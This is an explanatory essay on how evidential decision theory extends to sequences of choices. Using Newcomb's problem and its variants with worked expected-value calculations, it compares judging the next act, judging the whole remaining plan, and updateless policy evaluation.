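# Judging acts or judging policies: evidential decision theory when a predictor responds to the agent's policy

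## Newcomb's problem, and the difference between an act and a policy

Evidential decision theory is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's options by expected utility, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the option. The best option is the one the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. The main rival, causal decision theory, weights outcomes by what the option would bring about. When taking an option is good news, it is usually because the option causes good outcomes, so the two theories usually agree. They disagree when an act is correlated with some fact the agent cannot change.

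Most of the literature on that disagreement concerns a single choice. But agents often make several choices in sequence and observe things along the way, and evidential decision theory then splits into versions that differ in what news the agent evaluates. The agent could evaluate the news that it takes a certain next act, the news that it follows a certain plan from here on, or the news that it has a certain rule for acting, judged as if the agent had not yet observed anything. Two agents with identical beliefs and desires can act differently because they evaluate different news.

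### Two boxes

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) was the first published discussion of it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time. The agent knows all of this and cares only about the money.

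| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes hold $1,000 more than one. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, develops this reply with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both boxes, so the agent knows the friend's advice without having to ask.

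One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is the rational choice. The chapter gives the usual causal answer, using the analogy that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by booking business class. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because they were offered a better pair of boxes, and they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both.

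Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious but that they split about evenly over what it was, in a remark quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Philosophers were still divided in 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for that year show 31% accepting or leaning toward one box and 39% toward two, among the 1,071 who knew the problem well enough to answer.

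A predictor can be "wrong 1% of the time" even if its forecasts carry no information about anyone. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody has that error rate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore states the accuracy separately for each act. Here too, 1% of the people who take one box find it empty, and 1% of the people who take both find the opaque box full.

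### The two formulas

Write a for an act, e for an outcome and u(e) for the utility of that outcome, which here is just the number of dollars. The evidential value of an act is the sum, over all outcomes, of the probability of the outcome given the act times its utility:

evidential value of a = Σₑ P(e|a) u(e)

The causal value has the same shape with a different probability in it:

causal value of a = Σₑ P(e|do(a)) u(e)

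The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To compute with it, we delete from the model whatever normally determines the act and set the act directly. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses populations to explain how conditioning on an act differs from intervening. Conditioning means averaging over the people who in fact do the act, while intervening means averaging over everybody, in an imagined world where something from outside makes them all do it. In Newcomb's problem, most people who in fact take one box have a full box, but forcing everybody to take one box would not change what is in the boxes.

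To get numbers out of this, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, introduce a hidden state, s: a fact that the agent cannot see and that may be correlated with its choice. Here s is the content of the opaque box. Both theories can now split the probability of an outcome according to s:

P(e|a) = Σₛ P(e|s,a) P(s|a)

P(e|do(a)) = Σₛ P(e|s,a) P(s)

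The first factor is the same in both lines because both agents agree on the payout given the content of the box and the act. The only difference is that an evidential agent uses P(s|a), its belief about the box given the act, while a causal agent uses P(s), its unconditional belief about the box.

Suppose that the agent starts out thinking the box as likely to be full as empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is full given one-boxing is

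(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99,

and the probability that it is full given two-boxing is 0.01. The causal agent sticks with 0.5 for both acts.

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

(Anyone checking these against the appendix of Everitt and colleagues will find 500,500 printed in one place for the last figure. That is a slip. Their table for a two-step version has 501,000, and so does the output of the code that Leike and Everitt wrote to go with the paper.)

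The causal preference for two boxes does not depend on the even prior. If the agent gives probability q to a full box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the gap is $1,000 for any q. The evidential preference for one box does depend on the predictor's accuracy, but the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. One-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as the error rate is below 49.95%.

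Neal argues that Newcomb's problem need not be science fiction, because a predictor relying on ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough to make evidential and causal decision theory disagree. In such realistic cases, Neal thinks the right choice is plainly to take both boxes. For nearly perfect prediction, Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and even causal decision theory would favour taking one box, since the agent's choice might be what causes that box to be filled. The standard example uses a 1% error rate to simplify the arithmetic, and a 40% error rate would not change which act either theory favours.

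The two theories therefore disagree about whether an act should change the agent's belief about the hidden state. Causal decision theorists hold that an act under the agent's own control should not change its beliefs about things the act cannot affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about the state, whether or not there is a causal link. When P(s|a) equals P(s) for every state, the two formulas give the same value and the disagreement disappears. The hidden state need not be a prediction. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, it is whether the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is then evidence of infection but does not cause it, and the evidential agent avoids petting the kitten. They include this example to show that evidential decision theory does not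 always do better, as Newcomb's problem alone might suggest.

### From acts to policies

An act is a choice made at a single moment. A policy is a rule that specifies an act for every history of acts and observations the agent might have.

A version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box shows the difference between an act and a policy. The agent first chooses whether to look, then takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. If it doesn't look, it needs only one instruction for the second step, so there are two policies that begin with not looking. If it looks, it needs one instruction for a full box and another for an empty one, so there are four policies that begin with looking. One of these four is to look, then take the opaque box alone if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An agent with this policy will perform only two acts, but its policy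 has three instructions, including the one it won't use.

In the original problem, the agent takes no earlier step and observes nothing before it chooses, so its policy specifies only one act. Learning that the agent's policy is to take one box is therefore the same as learning that it takes one box, and judging the act must give the same answer as judging the policy. Everitt and colleagues note that their two sequential versions of evidential decision theory coincide for one-step decisions.

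That stops being true when the agent also has a later choice to make. In the version where the agent can first look inside the box, the decision whether to look is no evidence about the contents, so an agent that adds only this act to its evidence still assigns a 50% probability to the box being full. If, at the same moment and with the same observations, it instead adds "I leave the box shut and then take it alone", it assigns 99%.

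Acts and policies can also differ as evidence once the agent has made an observation. After the agent sees the million, taking one box is no further evidence about the box. But before the agent looked, adopting the rule "take one box if it is full" might have been strong evidence that the million was there. This difference does not arise in causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act, because an intervention on a later act is no evidence about anything earlier.

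The claim that acts and policies coincide in a one-step problem has one exception, which is an agent that randomises. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) allow the agent to take one box with probability p, and the predictor responds to p rather than to the act that chance selects. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a version with a fallible predictor. At 99% accuracy, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.98p + 0.01. With the dollar amounts above, the policy is worth 11,000 + 979,000p, which ranges from $11,000 for a sure two-boxer to $990,000 for a sure one-boxer, the same two figures as before. The best policy is therefore to take one box for certain, but at any fixed p, including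 p = 1, the act of taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

Defenders of two-boxing have long considered a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two camps, on which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, so that the predictor fills the box, even if the act of one-boxing is still irrational when the agent chooses. Whether this reconciles the camps or only restates their disagreement depends on whether the agent should judge dispositions or acts.

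### What the predictor forecasts

What the predictor forecasts also matters. In the original problem, it forecasts an act. If the agent will see inside the opaque box before choosing, the predictor could instead forecast a response, namely what the agent would do if it saw a full box. That forecast can be right or wrong even if the agent never sees a full box.

An agent that looks inside the box before choosing can respond in four ways. The third column below gives the contents that would make a forecast of the agent's act correct. The fourth column gives what a flawless predictor does if it fills the box only for agents that would take one box on seeing it full.

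| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Forecasting the act | Forecasting the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | Full |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | Empty |
| One box | Both boxes | Either works | Full |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither works | Empty |

The agent in the bottom row is a contrarian, which takes both boxes if it sees that the box is full and just the one box if it sees that it is empty. No predictor can correctly forecast this agent's act and also fill the box only when it forecasts that the agent will take one. But a predictor can correctly forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. The contrarian would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the forecast is correct even though the agent then takes only the empty box. Everitt and colleagues, who call this policy the "paradox-lover", avoid the contradiction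 by adding noise. Their model ties the content of the box to the act the agent actually takes, even when the agent has looked inside first, but leaves a 1% chance of a mismatch.

When the predictor forecasts an agent's responses, the agent's winnings can depend on an instruction it never carries out. The contrarian never sees a full box, but it misses out on a million because of what it would have done with one.

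### Plans that the agent will still want to follow

An agent that adopts a policy might not follow it later. Suppose the agent plans to look inside the opaque box and then take only that box, whatever it contains. If it sees the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. An agent that goes by what it knows after looking takes both boxes in either case, so it abandons the plan even though the plan covered both possibilities.

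A policy is time-consistent if every step is still the best act, by the agent's own standard, when that step arrives. In symbols, if π is the policy and V(h,a) is the value of taking act a after history h and following π from then on, then π(h) must be an act that maximises V(h,a) for every history h. Everitt and colleagues treat time inconsistency as bad planning, since the agent has wrongly anticipated its own behaviour. One familiar cause is a planning horizon that moves forward as time passes, which they remove by giving the agent a fixed lifetime. In the looking case the lifetime is fixed, but the planned act still stops being best by the agent's standard because the agent's evidence has changed.

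Whether an agent is time-consistent "by the agent's own standard" depends on what that standard is. An agent that kept ranking whole policies by the beliefs it held before observing anything would have no reason to abandon a plan it had ranked first. Evidential decision theorists can choose among three standards. On the action-evidential view, the agent conditions only on its observations and its next act, and does so afresh at each step. On the policy-evidential view, it conditions on its observations, its next act and its whole remaining policy. On the updateless view, it picks the policy with the best expected utility by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then follows that policy.

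## Judging the next act on the evidence now held

The action-evidential view is the simplest way to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices. On this view, the agent conditions only on what it has observed and its next act.

### The case for judging one act at a time

Evidential decision theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to *an introduction to evidential decision theory*, Jeffrey advised choosing the act with the highest news value, or evidential value. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that following this advice leads to better decisions than thinking about what acts cause.

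How good a piece of news is depends on what you already know. An example from Ahmed's earlier book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), shows what can go wrong if an agent ignores part of its evidence. Every Monday, people can pay a dollar for a medical check-up. Of those who go, 90% are ill that week, compared with 10% of those who stay at home, because people go when they feel unwell. If you are well, staying at home is worth 2 and going is worth 1. If you are ill, staying at home is worth −1 and going is worth 0. On these statistics alone, staying at home is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 and the check-up is worth only 0.1.

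But suppose you have had dizzy spells all weekend and are almost sure you are ill. You now belong to a narrower group, people with dizzy spells, and nearly all of them are ill whether or not they see the doctor. For them the check-up is worth about 0 and staying at home about −1, so you should go. Evidential decision theory gives this answer if the agent conditions on both the dizzy spells and the act.

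That argument supports using all of one's present evidence. There are two reasons to add only the next act to that evidence, and not later acts. First, the next act is the only one the agent can perform now. It can forecast its later choices, but it will probably know more when it makes them. Second, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, an action-evidential agent predicts each observation only from events that come before it. An agent that conditioned on its whole plan would also draw conclusions from what it would do in hypothetical situations, most of which will never arise.

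A causal decision theorist will object to treating even the next act as evidence. Ahmed answers that an agent's decision-making is as open to outside influence as its digestion, so the agent can learn something about the world from what it decides.

### The value as a recursion

With h again for the history so far, π for the policy and e now for the next observation, the action-evidential value of taking act a after h, and following π from then on, is

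V(h,a) = Σₑ P(e|h,a) [u(e) + V(hae)]

P(e|h,a) is the probability of the next observation given the history and the next act, but not any later acts. u(e) is the utility of the observation itself. The history hae is the old history with the new act and observation added. V(hae) is the value of doing what π prescribes at that point, and is zero once the agent's lifetime is over.

A later act therefore enters the calculation only inside V(hae), when the agent comes to choose it. It then counts as evidence, along with everything the agent would have observed by that point.

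The hidden state comes in as it does for a single choice, with the history added to the evidence:

P(e|h,a) = Σₛ P(e|s,h,a) P(s|h,a)

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every act a probability above zero, because the agent cannot condition on an act it is certain it won't take.

To find the best policy, the agent works backwards. It first finds the best act at the last step for each history that could lead there. It then puts the values of those acts into the formula for the step before, and so on back to the present. The resulting policy is time-consistent because the agent predicts its later choices by the same standard it will use to make them.

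The action-evidential value has a technical advantage over its causal counterpart because it doesn't depend on which uncertainties the modeller puts into the hidden state and which they treat as plain chance. It depends only on the probabilities of acts and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that the modeller's choice can change what a causal agent does even if all those probabilities stay the same.

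### Newcomb with looking

Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Looking carries no penalty, and the box is initially equally likely to be full or empty. Deciding to look gives no evidence about the contents, and the 1% error rate is the same whether or not the agent has looked.

There are six policies, with names from Everitt and colleagues and values from Leike and Everitt's code.

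| Policy | Name | Action-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | Incurious one-boxer | $990,000 |
| Look, take both boxes either way | Curious two-boxer | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | Fatalistic | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | Paradox-lover | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box either way | Curious one-boxer | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | Incurious two-boxer | $11,000 |

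Start with the second step. If the agent hasn't looked, it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

If the agent has looked in the box, neither act is further evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes and the extra $1,000 whatever it has seen. As in the check-up example, the agent has moved to a narrower group, from people facing Newcomb's problem to those who face it and can see what is in the box.

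Now go back to the first step. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, so looking is worth

0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

Not looking is worth 990,000, so it leaves the box shut.

The curious and incurious one-boxers both end by taking one box, but the curious one's policy is worth barely half as much. When the agent works out what it will see, the only evidence it has added is that it looks, and this leaves the chance of a full box at 50%.

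If somebody were about to open the box in front of the agent, the agent would pay any amount below $489,000, the difference between $990,000 and $501,000, to keep it shut. This assumes that paying is no more evidence about the contents than not looking is. The maximum depends on the predictor's accuracy. With an error rate of 40%, blind one-boxing is worth $600,000 and the agent would pay up to $99,000. A causal agent would pay nothing, because it takes both boxes and expects $501,000 whether or not it looks.

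To a causal decision theorist, the payment is a pure waste. Suppose the agent pays the full $489,000 and then takes one box. Whether or not that box is full, the agent ends up $490,000 worse off than if it had looked and taken both boxes. If the box is full, it leaves with $511,000 instead of $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it loses $489,000 instead of gaining $1,000.

In this model, people who look and then take both boxes mostly find the box empty, so $501,000 overestimates what they get. Counting the later two-boxing as evidence from the start would lower the value of looking to $11,000. But the action-evidential agent can't yet count it when deciding whether to look, and by the time it chooses both boxes, it has seen inside the box and no longer needs the evidence.

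### Should anyone pay to avoid free information?

There is a well-known argument that free information is never worth refusing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, and Skyrms later restated it as a comparison between choosing now and choosing after a cost-free experiment. Let U(a|e) be the expected utility of act a given the observation e. Then

value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a|e)

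value of looking first = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a|e)

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best act for each observation it might make. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high as that of an agent that chooses now and has to pick one act for all of them.

*Don't look now* (Ahmed and Salow, 2017) illustrates this with a bet on the racehorse Red Rum that wins or loses $1. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet's expected value is zero. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse's chance of winning is 80% after a forecast of a win and 20% after a forecast of a loss. An agent that hears the forecast before deciding will bet only if the tipster forecasts a win, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30.

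This looks awkward for the action-evidential view. Its main appeal was that an agent should use everything it knows, yet in this case an agent who follows it will give up almost half a million dollars to avoid learning one more thing. The view doesn't contradict itself, because using the evidence one has is different from collecting more. But people who find it obvious that an agent should use its evidence will usually find it just as obvious that the agent should collect more.

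Good's argument uses the same P(e) in both lines, though, and this assumption fails in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows that an evidential agent must believe two things for the argument to work. First, for every act a, each observation is as likely given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent chooses now and takes a. Second, once the observation and the act are fixed, looking makes no difference to the outcome.

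In Newcomb with looking, the requirement about outcomes holds because looking doesn't change what a full box pays. The requirement about observations fails because the probability that the box is full is 99% if the agent takes one box blind, 1% if it takes both boxes blind, and 50% if it looks.

In Schwarz's version, the predictor also takes into account how the agent responds to the offer of a look, and looking is a sign that the box is empty. Everitt and colleagues' version shows that the agent can refuse to look even without these features. In their version, looking isn't evidence either way about what the box contains, and the agent refuses only because one-boxing without looking is such strong evidence that the box is full.

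So an evidentialist can refuse to look without contradicting Good's theorem. This doesn't settle much, because a causal decision theorist would accept the premise that fails in this case, while an evidential one wouldn't. The critic's complaint was that an agent shouldn't pay to remain ignorant of a fact that is already fixed, and that complaint doesn't depend on Good's theorem.

Another reply is that causal agents sometimes avoid information too. In Schwarz's example "Middle Knowledge", a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either. Someone who saw her do it offers the agent a note stating which box has the money, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is true. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can expect $1. If it reads the note, it will take the box named there and can expect 90 cents, so a causal agent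 leaves the note unread.

In a second example, "Rain", a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she forecast that the agent would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she forecast that it wouldn't. The other box is empty. A causal agent that thinks the two forecasts equally likely prefers the white box, which has an expected value of $1. But if it looks out to check for rain, it will become confident that she forecast this and will take the black box. Before looking, it values the black box at only 50 cents, so it would rather not look. Maher reaches the same general result in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*: under causal decision theory, it may be better to avoid a cost-free observation when observing is evidence for something it doesn't cause and that evidence could change a later choice.

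This reply works against anyone who treats "never refuse free information" as a law of rationality and also accepts causal decision theory. It doesn't show that $489,000 is a sensible price in Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent would pay nothing.

Ahmed and Salow have a more constructive answer. Their doubts about Good's theorem do not involve predictors. One of their cases is an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it favours "even" when the truth is "odd". The agent is then offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. After a glance it will always buy the losing one. It can work this out in advance, so it should not look at the clock.

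They defend a weaker principle in place of Good's theorem: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. "Depend" here includes doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so being able to do this can't leave the agent worse off.

Newcomb with looking fits the principle well. If a machine opened the box out of the agent's sight and followed instructions given beforehand, the agent would have no reason to pay to avoid it, since the agent could instruct the machine to take one box whatever it found. Looking in person is worse because the agent loses that option, as it will take both boxes once it has seen the contents. An agent that pays not to look is therefore paying to avoid its own response to the information.

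A two-boxer may ask in response why an agent that already knows it would take both boxes whatever it saw doesn't take both boxes now. Ahmed answers in the 2014 book that choosing with and without the information are different problems, and different acts can be rational in them. Before the agent looks, one-boxing is better by $979,000, and afterward, two-boxing is better by $1,000. An evidentialist can accept both judgements. The drawback is that the agent regards its own future self, which has the same desires and better information, as someone to guard against.

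### Paying for a worse signal

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) criticize evidential decision theory in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they don't rest their case on the refusal to look. They discuss a similar example in which the agent pays $1 to keep the contents of the box secret, and they grant that the agent gets something for the dollar. The agent would rather commit itself to one-boxing for free, but since it can't, it is worth paying a small fee to stop its later self from choosing differently.

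Their paper takes its title from the philosopher David Lewis, who complained in 1981 that the evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational". They agree with Lewis but don't think Newcomb's problem proves him right, so they offer a case where no later choice depends on the information.

John's kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will free him, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. In each of two rounds, a device shows him a light. The light is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red however the coin landed. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

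If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be someone who sees red twice, in which case the second light provides no evidence and the chance of torture is still 90%. Or he may be someone who saw green first and red second, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance is 50%. He can't tell which, so his confidence should be somewhere between 50% and 90%. Paying is evidence that he is less likely to be tortured, so if he fears torture enough, he should pay according to evidential decision theory.

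Paying doesn't help him, because the coin has already landed and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. People who pay see the red light more often, so seeing it is weaker evidence of how the coin landed.

An evidentialist can dispute the probabilities. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. If so, the chance of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, and the objection fails. Isaacs and Levinstein block this reply by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John can then never have the same experience twice, so the dispute no longer matters. After a dim red light, the chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. They say the case can also be rebuilt without memory loss, using a twin who is sure to make the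 same choices.

Ahmed has argued that a theory deserves the ostrich label only if it recommends tampering with one's beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill. They don't much care about the label, and it seems to make no difference to John, who loses a dollar or two for nothing either way.

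One-boxers usually defend their choice by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich. That argument doesn't help here, because John's payment leaves him with less money and the same chance of torture. In a 2021 book, Ahmed accepts that the theory recommends "options that scramble their own signals of bad news", and finds such recommendations defensible. This position is consistent, but it accepts the consequence that the critics find absurd.

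Isaacs and Levinstein allow that the verdict might change if an act must also still look best on the assumption that the agent will do it. They doubt this requirement, because in some problems no act meets it.

Their comparison with migraines shows more exactly where the problem arises. A company warns you the day before each migraine, and for an extra fee it will also send false warnings, so that a warning is less alarming. Before any warning arrives, evidential decision theory gives you no reason to pay the fee, because the number of migraines stays the same. After a warning, though, learning that you had paid would be good news, because the warning might be false.

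John is in the same position. Before the first light, he has a 50% chance of torture whether or not he pays, so he would keep his dollar. He pays only because he judges the act after seeing red and includes that observation in his evidence, as the action-evidential view requires. It is hard to blame a later self's bad choice here, because no later choice affects whether he is tortured.

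## Judging the whole remaining plan: policy-evidential value

On the policy-evidential view, the agent adds its whole remaining plan to its evidence, as well as its next act. When it decides whether to look inside the opaque box, it should consider that it will take both boxes afterwards.

The argument for this resembles the argument for counting the dizzy spells in the check-up example. An agent should use everything it knows, and it often knows how it will choose later. The action-evidential agent works out that it will take both boxes if it looks. It uses this conclusion to calculate what it would win from a full box or an empty one, but ignores it when estimating how likely the box is to be full. Everitt and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to the action-evidential view. They describe the choice as one between updating on "what I do next" and updating on "the kind of agent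 I am".

### Conditioning on a plan

To condition on a policy, the agent needs an event it can assign a probability to. Everitt and colleagues use the event that the history fits the policy from now to the end of the agent's lifetime. A history can contain any observations, and it fits if every act from now on is the one the policy prescribes given what happened before it.

With the same symbols as before, the policy-evidential value of taking act a after history h, and following π from then on, is

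V(h,a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, the rest of the history fits π) [u(e) + V(hae)]

The policy-evidential formula differs from the action-evidential formula only by also conditioning the probability on the rest of the plan. No plan remains after the last act, so the two values are the same at the final step.

The new probability is calculated over every possible future in which the agent follows π. Each future's weight is the product of the probabilities along it, including those that the agent's model gives to the agent's own acts. The probability of an observation is the share of the total weight in futures where that observation comes next. A future in which π calls for an unlikely act therefore has little weight.

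The lifetime has to be finite. A policy that covers infinitely many steps usually has probability zero, and the agent can't condition on that.

Everitt and colleagues require the policy an agent adopts to be time-consistent as well as high in value. The agent therefore can't improve its prospects by planning something it won't do.

### Why causal decision theory doesn't divide in the same way

For a causal agent, intervening on the whole remaining plan gives the same forecast of the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. In symbols, this result, Proposition 7 of Everitt and colleagues, is

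P(e | h, do(π from now on)) = P(e | h, do(π's next act))

To see why it holds, write the probability of a whole future as a product. It contains the agent's present belief about the hidden state, a factor for each observation, and a factor for each of the agent's acts. Intervening on the acts deletes their factors. What remains after the next observation is a string of probabilities for later observations, and if we add these up over everything the agent might observe, they come to 1. So the later steps drop out, which leaves

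Σₛ P(s|h) P(e|s,h,a),

where a is the next act. This is the same as the probability from intervening on the next act alone.

If the agent conditions on its later acts instead, their factors stay in the product. In the looking problem, the factor for taking one box after looking is 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. These factors don't cancel, so the plan changes the agent's probability of seeing the million.

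The proof assumes that interventions are only on the agent's acts. Barnett proposes a policy-based causal decision theory in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, where the causal model has a separate node for the agent's policy. If the predictor's forecast depends on that node, then intervening on the policy, unlike intervening on an act, can change the forecast. Proposition 7 doesn't rule this out, because its model has no policy node.

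### What it is worth to look

Suppose the agent plans to look and then take one box whatever it sees. Before the agent conditions on this plan, it considers the box equally likely to be full or empty. Conditioning gives a full box a weight of 0.5 × 0.99 and an empty one a weight of 0.5 × 0.01, so the probability of a full box is 99% and the plan is worth $990,000. If the agent plans to look and take both boxes, the same calculation gives a 1% chance of a full box, and the plan is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

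The policy-evidential values for all six policies, from Leike and Everitt's code, are below.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Would the agent still take those boxes when the time came? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | Yes |
| Don't look, take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | No |
| Look, take one box either way | $500,000 | $990,000 | No |
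| Look, take both boxes either way | $501,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | No |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | No |

Looking and then taking one box ties for the highest policy-evidential value, but the agent wouldn't follow that plan. After looking, it has only the choice of boxes left, with no later act to condition on, so it takes both, as the action-evidential agent would. Looking is then worth only $11,000, so the policy-evidential agent also leaves the box shut.

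The action-evidential agent would look for less money than the policy-evidential agent. Suppose each is offered $600,000 to look, and the offer is no evidence about the contents of the box. For the action-evidential agent, looking is then worth 501,000 + 600,000 = $1,101,000. This is more than the $990,000 it expects from taking one box without looking, so it accepts. For the policy-evidential agent, looking is worth only 11,000 + 600,000 = $611,000, so it refuses.

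The action-evidential agent accepts any offer above $489,000, which is also the most it would pay to keep the box shut. The policy-evidential agent accepts only offers above 990,000 − 11,000 = $979,000, so the two agents disagree about offers between these amounts.

### Agents that know what they will do

One could blame this gap on the agent's beliefs about itself rather than on the action-evidential view. Everitt and colleagues' model gives the agent an even chance of taking one box after it looks, but the agent can work out that it would take both. Leike and Everitt accept this kind of mismatch. In the notes to their code, they explain that the agent's prior over its own acts needn't give a high probability to the acts it ends up taking, and they treat the prior as partial information about the agent.

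The gap would shrink if the agent had a better model of itself. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it will carry out the rest of the plan after taking the next act. Then conditioning on the rest of the plan can change the probability of any observation by at most 5 percentage points. If the agent is certain, conditioning changes nothing and the two values are equal.

How much the agent should then pay not to look depends on how accurate the predictor is about agents that look. If it is still right 99% of the time, looking is strong evidence that the box is empty, and looking is worth $11,000 on both views. If it is no better than chance, looking is worth $501,000 on both views.

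Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes an agent of the first sort, a "reflective evidentialist" that expects to go on following evidential decision theory. It reasons that if it looks, it will take both boxes, so the predictor has probably forecast this and left the opaque box empty. Wells's predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent will pay up to 900,000 − 101,000 = $799,000 not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein likewise assume that their agent knows from the start which theory it will follow later. It expects to see an empty box if it doesn't pay, so it pays $1 to keep the contents secret. Neither agent needs a special rule for conditioning on plans, because each conditions only on its next act and already knows what will follow.

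A more complicated case from Wells, called Newcomb Coin Toss, can be used to show how costly it is to leave a foreseeable choice out. A fair coin has put either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which, and has then set a light:

- If the box holds the check and the predictor forecast that the agent would take it for free, the light is on.
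- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor forecast that the agent would buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tossed another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

If the agent doesn't see the light, buying the box gives no evidence about its contents, so the agent takes it for free and expects (6,000 − 4,000)/2 = $1,000 before the fee. But an evidential agent that sees the light buys the box whether the light is on or off. If the light is on, buying suggests that the predictor forecast buying, in which case the light is on only if the box holds the check. If the light is off, taking the box for free suggests that it holds the invoice, which is worse news than buying would be. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, buying is worth about $2,900 if the light is on and about −$3,700 if it is off.

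Now suppose the agent thinks it is as likely to buy the box as not, even if it looks. The action-evidential agent expects the light to be on half the time, so looking is worth about (2,900 − 3,700)/2 = −$400. Paying the fee is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −$1,000, so this agent looks. The policy-evidential agent takes into account that it will buy the box. The light is on for only 25.5% of people who buy, so looking is worth about 0.255 × 2,900 − 0.745 × 3,700, or roughly −$2,000. That is worse than paying the fee, so this agent pays.

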